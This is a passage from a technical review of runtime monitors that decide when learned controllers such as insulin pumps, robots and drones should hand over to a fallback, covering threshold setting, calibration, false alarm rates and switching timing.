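To set the threshold, Zhang collected states in which the learned controller did much worse than the reference controller and chose a value that a target share of them would exceed. With a target of 90%, the system used the fallback in 75.8% of held-out episodes. It removed 94.0% of the critical constraint-cost gap (the excess in penalties over the reference controller in the critical states) and 90.7% of the corresponding reward gap. With a target of 80%, the system used the fallback in 61.5% of episodes and removed 88.0% of the constraint-cost gap.

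A fallback that took over 75.8% of episodes at random would remove at most about 75.8% of the gap on average, so only the reduction beyond that can be attributed to the score. The score did better than random selection, since the 24.2% of episodes left to the learned controller contained at most 6% of the gap. The episodes that the monitor handed over averaged at least five times as much of the gap as those it left.

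Still, it is hard to call a controller the main one when a monitor replaces it three times out of four. That rate could be reasonable if most of the held-out episodes were unfamiliar, but Zhang's fallback results do not separate ordinary days from unusual ones, and an operator would mainly want to know the rate on ordinary days. The learned controller's potential advantage is that it can plan battery use over the whole day, which the one-step optimiser cannot do. Speed is not an obvious advantage, since the controller acts only once an hour and an optimiser has plenty of time. To justify the learned controller, a designer would have to show that planning ahead saves enough money in the episodes where it stays in control, compared with running the optimiser all the time. All of these results come from simulation, where the optimiser's model of the network is much more accurate than it would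 be on an ageing real network.

### Combining unfamiliar observations with uncertain actions

A robot can handle many situations that its training data did not include. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces FIPER, a monitor that raises an alarm only if both the observations are unfamiliar and the robot's planned actions are uncertain. The robots learn by imitating human demonstrations, and their controllers generate random samples of the next several movements.

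FIPER scores observations with two networks. The first has random weights that never change, and the second is trained on successful runs to copy the first's output. The second matches the first closely only on observations like those in training, so the difference between their outputs serves as an anomaly score.

For the actions, FIPER samples many possible movements, sorts them into bins and calculates their entropy, which is higher when the samples spread over more bins. Variance would be misleading here. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, and four of eight sampled movements go 10 cm left while the other four go 10 cm right. The variance is 100 cm², but the samples fill only two bins, so the entropy is 1 bit. Eight movements spread evenly from 10 cm left to 10 cm right, some of them straight into the obstacle, have a variance of only 43 cm² but an entropy of 3 bits if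 each falls into its own bin.

FIPER sums each score over a short window of recent steps so that a single odd image does not trigger an alarm. Römer and colleagues set the thresholds using only successful runs, with 50 for each of three simulated tasks and ten for each of two real tasks, folding a rope and pushing a chair. They compared alarms that require both scores to exceed their thresholds with alarms that require only one. The last column gives the average time of a correct alarm as a share of the longest allowed run.

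| Alarm rule | Threshold | Failures detected | Successful runs flagged | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores high | Varies over time, no guarantee | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both scores high | Conformal band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either score high | Conformal constant | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Either score high | Varies over time, no guarantee | 100% | 95% | 2% |

Requiring both scores cut the false alarm rate from 95% to 35% with the same type of threshold, but the combination missed 9% of failures. In one simulated task, pushing a T-shaped block, the observation score alone flagged nearly every run at the start and was barely better than chance. Most of the useful information came from the actions. Averaged over the five tasks, the action score alone reached a balanced accuracy of 0.74 (the mean of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged). The combination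 reached 0.78 but raised alarms slightly later.

The best-performing thresholds lack a conformal guarantee on false alarms, and no version guarantees a maximum miss rate, because that would require examples of failures. A rule that raises an alarm only when both scores are high misses every failure in which either one stays low, such as when a robot moves confidently in a strange situation or acts on a false reading that looks ordinary. Römer and colleagues suggest raising an alarm when either score is high if a failure could injure someone. With the conformal constant threshold, that rule would interrupt more than half of the successful runs, so it suits only a fallback that causes little disruption.

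## Setting the threshold for abstaining

A monitor needs a threshold to turn its score into a decision, and changing the threshold can greatly change the false alarm rate, as it did for the robot monitor FIPER. Designers can derive the threshold from how much harm a wrong action would do and how much the fallback would do. If they cannot estimate these harms, they can choose a tolerable rate of false alarms or misses and calculate the threshold from recorded cases.

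### Chow's rule for control

Chow's rule sets the point at which a classifier should reject a case. *Towards Reliable Time Series Forecasting Under Future Uncertainty* (Feng, Lai and colleagues, 2025) gives a form of the rule in which a wrong answer has a penalty of 1, a rejection has a fixed penalty *c*, and a right answer has no penalty. If the most probable class has probability *P*, answering has an expected penalty of 1 − *P*, so the classifier should reject the case if 1 − *P* is greater than *c*. The penalty *c* has to be below 0.5 because, with two classes, the better guess is wrong at most half the time, so rejection would never be worthwhile with a higher penalty.

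In control, the cost of rejecting is whatever harm the fallback does, and this changes with the state of the machine or patient. For a state *s*, the rule becomes:

abstain if expected harm of acting in *s* > expected harm of the fallback in *s*

Suppose a correct action does no harm, a wrong one does harm *H*, and the model's action is wrong with probability *p*. If the fallback's expected harm is *F*(*s*), the system should abstain when *p* × *H* > *F*(*s*), or

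*p* > *F*(*s*) ÷ *H*

Suppose a wrong dose from the insulin pump causes 50 units of harm, and using the preset rate causes 2 when glucose is steady (illustrative numbers in arbitrary units). The pump should then abstain when the chance of error exceeds 4% (2/50). After a meal, glucose climbs at the preset rate, so the fallback causes 10 units of harm and the threshold rises to 20%. At a 10% chance of error, acting has an expected harm of 5, so the pump should abstain when glucose is steady but act after a meal.

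A single threshold of 10% would be wrong both at night and after a meal. At night, the model would act at a 7% chance of error, for an expected harm of 3.5, compared with 2 for abstaining. After a meal, the pump would abstain at a 15% chance of error, for a harm of 10, compared with an expected 7.5 for acting. The harm of a wrong dose also varies. If glucose is already low and a wrong dose has a harm of 200, the night-time threshold drops to 1%.

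The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms. A clinician who cannot put a number on the harm of a wrong dose may still be able to judge that it is between 10 and 50 times as bad as an hour on the preset rate, which puts the threshold between 2% and 10%. The fallback's harm has to include its later effects. If the monitor will keep the pump on the preset rate for an hour, *F*(*s*) is the harm of that whole hour.

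The rule also needs a probability of error, so an anomaly score must first be converted into one. *SNAP-UQ* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for neural networks on microcontrollers that does this with a rising curve fitted to labelled development data, which can include corrupted inputs. One of the paper's two fitting methods, isotonic regression, in effect groups cases with similar scores and uses each group's observed error rate, merging neighbouring groups wherever the rate would otherwise fall as the score rises. As an illustration, if 10 of 200 pump readings with scores between 6 and 8 led to wrong doses, the estimate for that range is 5%, which is high enough to abstain at night but not after a meal. Errors in the conversion directly affect this decision. If the estimate is 3% but the true probability is 9%, the pump acts at night with an expected harm of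 4.5, when abstaining would have had an expected harm of 2.

### Risk–coverage curves

Designers who cannot yet quantify harm usually start with a risk–coverage curve, which plots selective risk at every possible coverage. For a controller, this curve is incomplete because it leaves out the fallback, although *Selective Prediction via Training Dynamics* (Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues, 2025) treats it as the complete performance profile of a model that may abstain.

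The ten illustrative pump cases show the difference. Each error is again the distance, in mg/dL, between glucose and its target after a dose the model chose. Lowering the threshold rejects the cases one at a time, starting with the highest uncertainty score. The "perfect ranking" column gives the selective risk of an imaginary score that always rejects the largest remaining error. The last two columns give the risk of the whole system if the fallback's average error is 25 or 40 mg/dL on whichever cases it receives.

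| Coverage | Selective risk | With perfect ranking | System risk, fallback 25 | System risk, fallback 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| 90% | 14.4 | 14.4 | 15.5 | 17.0 |
| 80% | 12.5 | 11.8 | 15.0 | 18.0 |
| 70% | 12.0 | 9.1 | 15.9 | 20.4 |
| 60% | 8.0 | 8.0 | 14.8 | 20.8 |
| 50% | 6.8 | 6.8 | 15.9 | 23.4 |

Selective risk falls with every row, so choosing a threshold by that column alone would always favor abstaining more often. With the better fallback, the system does best at 60% coverage, although 80% is almost as good and ten cases are far too few to tell which is better. With the worse fallback, it does best at 90% coverage, and at 70% it does worse than a pump that never abstains.

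Feng and colleagues include this cost in their theory by adding a fixed charge *λ* for each rejected forecast:

total risk = average of (loss if accepted, 0 if rejected) + *λ* × share rejected

This is the system risk for a fallback whose harm is the same in every state. They argue that their method does no worse than rejecting forecasts at random, but this follows from their assumption that it selects at least as well as chance. Random rejection is also a weak baseline, because it is worse than never abstaining whenever *λ* exceeds the model's average loss.

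Their experiments leave out the penalty for rejecting and report only the error of the remaining forecasts. On one set of electricity-transformer temperatures, that error was 0.1686 with no rejection, 0.1590 after rejecting 2% of forecasts, 0.1438 after 10% and 0.1374 after 16%. These results imply that the first 2% rejected had an average error of about 0.64, those between 6% and 10% about 0.31, and those between 12% and 16% about 0.21. A fallback forecaster with an error of 0.30 on such cases would be worth using for roughly the first 10%. Beyond that, it would replace forecasts better than its own. The best threshold is therefore the point where the model and the fallback would do equally well on the next case to reject, as in Chow's rule.

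A curve can also reveal a bad score or a mistake in a table. Lamaakal and colleagues report that the error rate among accepted corrupted images rises from 9.6% at 95% coverage to 10.4% at 90% and 12.7% at 80%. With a useful score, rejecting more images should lower the error rate, so either the columns are mislabelled or the score rejects the easier images.

### Calibrating on normal cases or on failures

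When people cannot agree on the harms, a designer can set the threshold by ranking scores from recorded cases, as in conformal calibration. The choice of cases determines which error the threshold limits.

The designer can use normal cases to set a threshold that limits false alarms. Suppose the designer has anomaly scores for 719 normal pump readings, drawn from many wearers and days so that they are roughly exchangeable with a new normal reading. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 720 ranks. If the threshold is the tenth-highest of the 719 scores, a new normal reading has a 10 ÷ 720, or 1.4%, chance of exceeding it. That is four false alarms a day, the number the wearer would tolerate. The 1.4% is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected. Even if the readings were independent, the threshold from any one set would have a 90% chance of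 giving between about two and six false alarms a day.

This calculation uses no data from failures, so it cannot limit how many failures the monitor misses. A monitor that scored every reading at random would pass the same test and catch 1.4% of failures.

Failure cases limit misses. Suppose the designer has scores for *m* failures and lets the monitor trigger at or above the lowest of them. It then misses a new failure only if that failure scores lower than all the recorded ones, which has a probability of 1 ÷ (*m* + 1). To keep this below a tolerated miss rate *δ*, the designer needs more than 1/*δ* − 1 recorded failures:

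| Tolerated miss rate *δ* | Failures needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | more than 9 |
| 5% | more than 19 |
| 1% | more than 99 |
| 0.1% | more than 999 |

With fewer failures than this, the only threshold that guarantees the miss rate is one at which the monitor always triggers.

The two methods can give incompatible thresholds. Suppose, for illustration, that the tenth-highest normal score is 8.0 and the lowest score among 20 recorded failures is 6.1. A threshold of 8.0 keeps false alarms to about four a day, but if three of the 20 failures score below it, the miss rate is probably around 15%. A threshold of 6.1 brings the miss rate under 5%, but if 22 of the 719 normal scores reach 6.1, the wearer gets nearly nine false alarms a day. No threshold satisfies both limits, so the designer needs either a better score or a fallback that the wearer would accept nine times a day.

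FIPER calibrates on successful runs alone, while Sinha and colleagues calibrate their drone's monitor on recorded perception failures. Failures are harder to collect than successful runs because they are rare in a good system and have to be separate events. Twenty consecutive readings from one detached sensor count as a single failure. A manufacturer can stage failures by loosening sensors, but the resulting guarantee covers only new failures that are exchangeable with the staged ones, so it would not extend to a production fault that makes a sensor read too low from the start. Recorded failures are also the ones that somebody noticed, so they are probably easier to detect than the rest.

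### Why most alarms are false

Neither calibration takes account of how common failures are, and this determines what an alarm means. Suppose one pump reading in 1,000 is anomalous, and the monitor detects 95% of anomalous readings and falsely flags 1% of normal ones (illustrative figures). In 1,000 readings, it gives on average 0.95 true alarms and 999 × 0.01 = 9.99 false ones. The share of alarms that are true is

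0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 9.99) = 8.7%

or about 9%. At 288 readings a day, the wearer gets roughly three false alarms every day and one true alarm every three or four days. Real faults tend to last, which makes the experience worse. If each fault affects 12 readings in a row, there is one fault about every six weeks, with some 120 false alarms in between.

Detecting more anomalies would barely increase the share of alarms that are true. Even if the monitor caught every anomaly, that share would rise only to 9.1%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%.

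The pump should still abstain after some alarms, even though 91% of them are false. If every anomalous reading would lead to a wrong dose, giving the dose after an alarm has an expected harm of 0.087 × 50, or about 4.3. The pump should therefore abstain at night, when the fallback has a harm of 2, but give the dose after a meal, when the fallback has a harm of 10. Frequent false alarms are acceptable if the fallback is silent and does little harm. They do more harm when each one wakes somebody, and people may learn to dismiss them all.

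Bayes' rule turns this into a threshold on the evidence. Before the monitor scores a reading, the odds that it is anomalous are 1 to 999. At night, abstaining is worthwhile once the odds reach 1 to 24, a 4% chance, so the score must be at least 999 ÷ 24, or about 42, times as common among anomalous readings as among normal ones. After a meal, the required odds are 1 to 4, which raises the ratio to about 250. An alarm from the monitor above has a ratio of 95 ÷ 1 = 95, which is enough at night but not after a meal.

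The required ratio also depends on the rate of anomalies. If a bad batch of sensors made one reading in 100 anomalous, the night-time ratio would fall from 42 to about 4, so the pump should then abstain on much weaker evidence.

### Withholding part of a forecast

Stradiotti and colleagues derive the best rule for each of the three ways their forecaster can abstain. Let *ρ*(*t*) be the expected loss at step *t*, given the readings so far.

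- **Whole forecast:** add up *ρ*(*t*) over all steps and withhold everything if the sum exceeds a threshold.
- **Later part:** keep the steps from 1 to *e*, choosing *e* so that the sum of *ρ*(*t*) − *γ* over the kept steps is as small as possible.
- **All but one interval:** choose both the first and last step to keep, again minimising the sum of *ρ*(*t*) − *γ*.

In the last two rules, *γ* is a reward for each step the forecaster keeps. If the smallest possible sum is zero, the forecaster withholds everything.

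In a hypothetical example, the pump's five forecast steps have expected squared errors of 60, 20, 30, 70 and 90 (mg/dL)², and the reward is 50.

| Step | Expected squared error | Error minus reward | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | +10 | +10 |
| 2 | 20 | −30 | −20 |
| 3 | 30 | −20 | −40 |
| 4 | 70 | +20 | −20 |
| 5 | 90 | +40 | +20 |

The five errors sum to 270, which exceeds the threshold of 250 for the whole forecast, so the forecaster withholds all of it. If it may withhold only the later part, it stops after step 3, where the running total is lowest. It keeps step 1, even though that step's error exceeds the reward, because it cannot keep the more accurate steps 2 and 3 without it. If it may keep any interval, it also drops step 1 and keeps only steps 2 and 3, for a total of −50. The average squared error is 36.7 for steps 1 to 3 and 25 for steps 2 and 3.

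In practice, Stradiotti and colleagues use the network's predicted variance as *ρ*(*t*) and choose *γ* by binary search on a separate set of series, until the forecaster keeps the required share of steps on average. Binary search works because a larger reward never shortens the forecasts, and it needs only the input series, not their outcomes.

In control, the reward *γ* can represent the expected loss of a fallback forecast. If that loss is *γ* at every withheld step, the same rule minimises the loss of the whole system. Searching for the *γ* that produces 80% coverage, for example, therefore amounts to guessing how good the fallback is. A designer who has measured the fallback's loss can set *γ* to that value, varying it by step if necessary, and this will determine the coverage.

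Stradiotti and colleagues tested the rules on 24 datasets, at six levels of coverage from 70% to 95%. When withholding whole forecasts, their method had lower selective risk than all three competitors on 22 datasets. It reduced the risk by an average of 14% compared with two methods that reject forecasts with wide prediction intervals, and by 19% compared with dropout. Withholding only the later part of a forecast reduced the risk by a further 7%, and allowing the kept part to be any interval reduced it by 2% more. The last gain is small because uncertainty usually grows with time, so the best interval nearly always starts at the first step, although on two datasets it started later for almost 40% of the series. Cutting every forecast at the same step did worst at every coverage level.

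The extra 2% is little use to a pump, which must set its next dose now and cannot skip the early steps. The 7% from dropping the later part could help a controller that can plan over a shorter horizon. These results cover only ambiguity, meaning forecasts for which the network predicts a wide range of outcomes. Stradiotti and colleagues leave the rejection of unfamiliar series to future work.

### Choosing which forecasts to reject

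Feng and colleagues reject forecasts for either novelty or ambiguity. An autoencoder compresses the input, and the system rejects it as novel if its Mahalanobis distance from the training data is too large. A second component estimates the variance of the forecast error and rejects the forecast as ambiguous if the variance is too high. In one test, novelty rejection alone lowered the error of the remaining forecasts by 5%, ambiguity rejection alone by 11%, and the two together by 14%. Part of the combined gain may come from rejecting more forecasts, because the system abstains whenever either check fails.

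The gain also varied greatly between datasets. When 10% of forecasts were rejected, one model's error fell by 15% on transformer temperatures but only 2% on exchange rates with the same forecast length. The rejected exchange-rate forecasts had an average error of about 0.10, compared with 0.086 for all forecasts. Almost any fallback worse than the model would have cancelled that gain.

In *Shapelets-Enriched Selective Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models*, Tomar, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) look for shapes that preceded bad forecasts. They run a ready-made forecaster on validation data and collect the windows in which its error was more than two standard deviations above average. They then learn short typical curves, called shapelets, from these windows. In use, the system discards the 20% of forecasts whose recent history most resembles a shapelet. An engineer can look at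 the matching shapelet to see why the system abstained, which is harder to do with a variance or a distance.

They report that discarding 20% of forecasts reduced a fine-tuned forecaster's error by 22.6% on average, but they count each discarded forecast as having zero error. Discarding 20% at random would therefore lower the reported error by about a fifth, even though the remaining forecasts would be no more accurate on average. Dividing the reported error after discarding by 0.8 gives the average error of the forecasts the system kept.

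| Dataset | All forecasts | Reported with shapelets | Average of kept forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.0512 | 0.0443 | 0.0554 |
| ETTh2 | 0.1304 | 0.0992 | 0.1240 |
| ETTm1 | 0.0264 | 0.0215 | 0.0269 |
| ETTm2 | 0.0646 | 0.0555 | 0.0694 |
| Exchange rates | 0.0776 | 0.0484 | 0.0605 |
| Road traffic | 0.1173 | 0.0933 | 0.1166 |

On three of the four transformer datasets (those whose names begin with ETT), the kept forecasts were worse on average than the full set, so the system had discarded better forecasts than it kept. Abstaining made little difference on Traffic and brought a substantial improvement only on the exchange rates, at 22%. Tomar and colleagues note that the shapelets missed error peaks in January 2018 on ETTh1, probably because the data had changed since the validation period. The scoring convention clearly shows how selective risk can mislead, because abstaining always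 looks good when using the fallback carries no penalty.

Rabanser and colleagues take their score from the forecaster's own network. They save copies of the model during training and reject an input if the later copies disagree with the final one. This gives something like an ensemble from a single training run, and an engineer can apply it to any model whose saved copies still exist.

*The Time-Energy Model* (Brusokas, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2025) trains extra layers to assign an "energy" to each pair of input and forecast, which measures how well the two fit together. It reports up to 49.1% lower error across five forecasters and five datasets. *FiTEM* (Brusokas, Tirupathi and Pedersen) extends the method to ready-made forecasters. It scores each forecast by comparing its energy with the average energy of slightly altered copies of the forecast. It then divides the range of scores into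 intervals, measures the average forecast error in each, and accepts the intervals with the smallest errors until it reaches the required coverage. Because it accepts intervals by their error rather than in order of score, the method also works if errors are largest at middling scores.

Their headline error reduction of 56.4% was the best case at 10% coverage. At that coverage, an insulin pump would use its fallback for 259 of the day's 288 doses. At 50% coverage and above, the best case was a 35.4% reduction.

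A score taken from a forecaster may fail on a new kind of data. In *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning*, Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2026) therefore train a separate metamodel that does not take the forecast as input. It uses features of the recent readings, such as their trend and spectrum, to predict the percentile of the forecast error within the same series. Because the features and the percentile are independent of scale, a metamodel trained on one collection of series can score another. It can also reject a case before the forecaster runs.

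The table shows the average relative error of the remaining forecasts in one of the tests by Inácio and colleagues, which used monthly tourism data. The metamodel came from another collection, and they adapted it using earlier tourism data.

| Score | None rejected | 5% rejected | 20% rejected | 40% rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metamodel | 0.288 | 0.278 | 0.249 | 0.215 |
| Variability of recent errors | 0.288 | 0.278 | 0.255 | 0.228 |
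| Width of prediction interval | 0.288 | 0.287 | 0.304 | 0.325 |
| Perfect ranking | 0.288 | 0.259 | 0.214 | 0.172 |

Rejecting the forecasts with the widest intervals raised the error among those that remained. At 40% rejection, the error was higher than the roughly 0.288 that random rejection would have left. On these series, wider intervals went with smaller relative errors. The variability of recent errors, which takes one line of code to compute, ranked forecasts almost as well as the metamodel here. In the other five tests, its average distance from the perfect ranking was 1.4 to 2.9 times the metamodel's, and the difference was statistically significant in four of them.

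Scoring forecasts by error percentile makes the metamodel portable, but it is a weakness for control because the percentile doesn't show how large the error is. A forecast at the 95th percentile may be off by 8 mg/dL for a wearer with very regular glucose and by 60 mg/dL for another. Both get the same score, although only the first error is harmless. Before using such a score in Chow's rule, a designer would have to convert it back into an expected error for each wearer.

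None of these experiments included a fallback or a control loop. A designer could still try recent error variability first, because it is simple and did better on average than interval width in all six of the metalearning tests. This measure works only if the true values arrive soon enough to calculate the errors. With a pump, a 30-minute forecast can be compared with the sensor reading half an hour later, if the sensor is working.

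### Abstention budgets

Operators often limit how often a system may abstain. A simple way to do this is to choose a threshold that rejects at most a set share of development cases, then keep it fixed. The system then abstains at a rate near that limit in normal conditions, and more often if inputs get worse.

Lamaakal and colleagues offer this option and also a controller that adjusts the threshold during operation. After each input, it calculates

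new threshold = old threshold + *κ* × (*A* − *b*)

where *A* is 1 if the system abstained and 0 if it did not, *b* is the budget, and *κ* is a small step size. Each abstention raises the threshold and each accepted input lowers it slightly, so the long-run abstention rate settles near *b*. The rule needs no labels and almost no memory, which suits a microcontroller.

It also raises the threshold just when real anomalies become common. Suppose, for illustration, that the pump has a budget of 2%, a step size of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.70. Each abstention raises the threshold by 0.049, and each accepted reading lowers it by 0.001. The sensor then fails, and every reading has an uncertainty score of 0.90.

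| Reading after the failure | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | abstain |
| 2 | 0.749 | abstain |
| 3 | 0.798 | abstain |
| 4 | 0.847 | abstain |
| 5 | 0.896 | abstain |
| 6 | 0.945 | let the model act |
| 7 to 50 | 0.944 falling to 0.901 | let the model act |
| 51 | 0.900 | abstain |

After 25 minutes on the fallback, the pump doses from a failed sensor for three and three-quarter hours. It then abstains once and returns to the model for about four more hours. The abstention rate settles at exactly the 2% the designer specified. With a smaller step size, the pump abstains for longer at first, but the result is the same. Under Chow's rule, a higher rate of anomalies should instead lower the evidence needed to abstain. Other methods of updating a threshold during operation have different aims, such as keeping interval coverage constant as conditions change, and need separate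 analysis.

An abstention budget makes sense when the fallback has limited capacity. In the UK air traffic failure, staff could enter about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, so rejecting a 61st would have delayed them all. Chow's rule already covers this case if the designer lets the fallback's harm rise with its workload. The threshold then rises as abstaining becomes more harmful, by an amount that still depends on the harm of a wrong action. A pump's preset rate has no queue, so the fifth abstention in a row does more harm than the first only because of its effect on glucose.

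Exceeding the budget is also evidence that the sensor may be faulty. If each reading has a 1% chance of a false alarm and false alarms are independent, three or more would occur among an hour's 12 readings in only about one hour in 5,000. Real false alarms cluster, so this happens more often, but three abstentions in an hour are still good reason to suspect the sensor. The pump should then stay on the fallback and prompt the wearer for a finger-stick reading.

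## Switching to the fallback in time, and back again

A monitor with a good score and a well-chosen threshold can still trigger too late. The fallback helps only if it takes over while the machine is in a state from which it can recover. Counting from the moment the fault begins, the delays must satisfy

detection + confirmation + the fallback's own manoeuvre < time until the hazard

Suppose a vehicle's position estimate goes wrong and the vehicle starts drifting sideways at 0.5 metres per second, 3 metres from the edge of the road (all numbers are illustrative). It will reach the edge in 6 seconds. The monitor needs a 2-second window of data to detect the fault and 1 more second to confirm it, and braking to a stop takes another 2.5 seconds. The vehicle therefore stops after 5.5 seconds, half a second before it would leave the road. At 0.6 metres per second, it would reach the edge in 5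 seconds, before it could stop.

The sum should use a value close to the worst case for each delay, because an average can hide the runs that end badly. For example, *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) describes a monitor that switches a walking robot to a balancing controller when it predicts a fall. Under the hardest pushes, an average of 0.58 seconds passed between a confident prediction of failure and the torso hitting the ground. A protective crouch that takes half a second (an illustrative figure) would fit within that average but come too late in the falls that leave less time, and the average doesn't show how many such falls there are.

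### Delays that the model leaves out

The fallback's manoeuvre often takes longer on a real machine than in the equations that model it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* tested a Simplex monitor on a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. Every 0.05 seconds, the monitor predicted where the learned controller's command would take the robot. If the verified fallback controller could not recover from there, the monitor switched to the fallback instead of carrying out the command. In simulations that used the same equations as the safety proof, looking one step ahead was enough in all 4,000 runs.

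On the real robot it was not. The table totals the results across three curvatures and three choices of verified controller, with the robot driving in circles while the experimenters injected steering faults.

| Look-ahead | Interventions | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

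The missing time was probably due to wheel slip, motor lag and acceleration limits, which the equations left out. Slow computation does not explain it, since the monitor never took more than 4.13 milliseconds to decide. A longer look-ahead compensates for these omissions but makes the monitor switch earlier. With a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, the monitor kept a neural network that had learned from human driving within 0.41 metres of an urban route in three runs, with about one short intervention per run.

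### Alarms that come after the last chance

For a robot arm, the time until the hazard is harder to define, because the last moment when help still works depends on the kind of help. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured that moment in simulation for controllers that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They saved the robot's complete state every few steps, restarted it several times from each saved state and estimated how often it would still finish the task. The deadline for each run is the latest state from which the robot has an estimated chance of at least 50% of finishing.

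One controller failed in 66 runs. Only 14 of those runs contained any state from which the robot had a 50% chance of success if it carried on. The number rose to 33 if the robot first followed a fixed recovery script (freeze, let go of any object, pull back), and the median deadline for starting the script was step 64 of 220. A monitor that triggers when the robot's hand stops making progress raised its alarm at step 133 on average. For a deliberately weakened version of the controller, though, the script reduced the number of recoverable failures.

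Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that every monitor they tested raised its alarm after the deadline for carrying on in more than half of the failures that had both a deadline and an alarm. But an alarm they placed at a random time was late in about 73% of the recoverable failures. The deadlines mostly fall early, so the lateness is weaker evidence against the monitors than it seems.

A late alarm saves only a little time by ending a run that is going to fail. The analysis counted a typical successful run as a tenth of a robot reset. On that scale, stopping a failing run at step 133 instead of step 220 saves about 0.09 resets, while stopping a good run by mistake loses about 1.24, because the robot must be reset and begin again. One false alarm therefore cancels the savings from about 14 detected failures. Since only 14% of runs failed, the progress monitor would have needed a false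 alarm rate below 1.0% to be worth using, but its actual rate was 7.25%. Even a detector that caught every failure at the first step would have had to stay below about 3%.

These figures depend on how often the controller fails. In three of six tests on weakened controllers, which failed more often, one monitor did lower the total cost. All the failures were also simulated runs that hit the time limit. If a robot could drop a glass or trap a hand, late alarms would be far more harmful, and false alarms would matter less by comparison.

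### Fallback-Safe MPC

Sinha and colleagues build the time condition into the controller. Their method, Fallback-Safe MPC, extends model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first command and plans again from new measurements. Fallback-Safe MPC gives a command only if a safe fallback would remain available one step later.

The designer first chooses how much perception error the controller must tolerate. For an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera, the tolerance was 1.3 metres in distance from the centre line and 7 degrees in heading. Any larger error counts as a perception fault. Raising the tolerance makes faults rarer, so the fallback takes over less often, but the controller then has to drive more cautiously all the time because its position and heading estimates could be off by that much.

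At every time step, the controller then does the following:

1. It makes a normal plan for the task, using the camera-based estimate of its position.
2. It makes a fallback plan that uses only the measurements it will still trust if the camera fails. For every disturbance and every tolerated error, this plan must stay within the safety limits and end in a recovery set, where the system can remain safe without the camera.
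3. It requires both plans to begin with the same command, and carries out that command.
4. If the monitor triggers at the next step, it follows the rest of the stored fallback plan. Otherwise it discards both plans and starts again.

The shared first command matters because nobody knows yet whether the camera will fail. Suppose a drone's normal plan is "forward, forward, forward" and its fallback plan is "forward, slow down, descend". After the first "forward", the drone can continue with either plan. If its camera then fails, it slows down and descends according to a plan made while the camera was still reliable. If the controller started planning the descent only after the failure, it would have to plan from an unknown position, and there might no longer be a safe descent.

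In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road on which it must not land. Fallback-Safe MPC slowed the drone and kept it able to land on the near side until it found a plan that could reach the far side. With a comparison controller that looked for a fallback only after the camera failed, the drone came down on the road. In another simulation, the camera failed during a landing. The drone using Fallback-Safe MPC abandoned the landing and climbed away, while one without a fallback plan crashed. Both simulations used a perfect monitor, so they tested only the planning.

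A real monitor makes mistakes, and it scores hundreds of images in a single run. Those scores are strongly correlated, so they cannot be treated as independent evidence. Sinha and colleagues therefore take one score from each recorded run, at the first step where the error exceeds the tolerance. The runs are independent, so ordinary calibration on failure cases applies to these scores. If the monitor triggers no later than the first fault, the stored fallback plan is still valid and later scores do not matter.

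The resulting guarantee is

probability of missing a fault ≤ *δ* + 1 ÷ (*n* + 1) + TV

where *δ* is the risk setting of the monitor, *n* is the number of recorded first faults and TV is the total variation distance between first faults in the calibration runs and in use. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. With *δ* = 8%, 49 recorded faults and no shift, the limit is 8% + 2% = 10% (illustrative numbers). If the shift is 5 percentage points, the limit rises to 15%. Without further assumptions, nobody can put a tight figure on the shift. It is zero if the operating conditions stay the same and the engineers collect the calibration runs with the same controller, using a supervisor that knows the true position and triggers at exactly the right step.

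The guarantee leaves no time to confirm an alarm, because an alarm one step after the first fault counts as a miss. To wait for a second alarm, a designer would have to set the tolerance below the error that the controller can handle, so that the wait begins with a small fault, before a dangerous one occurs.

Sinha and colleagues tested the whole system in a photorealistic flight simulator. A neural network trained on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings, estimated the aircraft's position on the runway. The aircraft taxied in conditions that could turn to rain, snow or darkness. Its fallback was to brake to a stop. The anomaly score was the reconstruction error of an autoencoder. The researchers calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900 more.

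With a risk tolerance of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. Over 80% of the runs that the fallback interrupted would otherwise have ended off the runway. False alarms (stops without any perception fault) were close to zero for tolerances down to 5%. This is a strong result for only 100 calibration runs, but the test runs had the same mix of weather as the calibration runs, which makes the shift term zero. A new airport or a dirty lens would make it nonzero.

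Fallback-Safe MPC never switches back to normal operation. Once the monitor triggers, the aircraft brakes and stays on the runway, even if the rain stops a minute later. Sinha and colleagues leave switching back to future work, because deciding when to trust the camera again would need a more complex statistical analysis.

### Checking whether an anomaly matters

A year later, the same three researchers and other colleagues addressed part of the problem in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi et al., 2024). Their system, AESOP, separates detecting an anomaly from deciding how to respond. Twenty times a second, a detector on a small onboard computer compares a description of the scene with stored descriptions of normal operation. If none is similar, a large language model assesses whether the anomaly is dangerous and which fallback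 suits it. For example, a drone about to land would need another landing site if there were burning debris on the landing pad, but not if there were a harmless, unusual object beside the pad.

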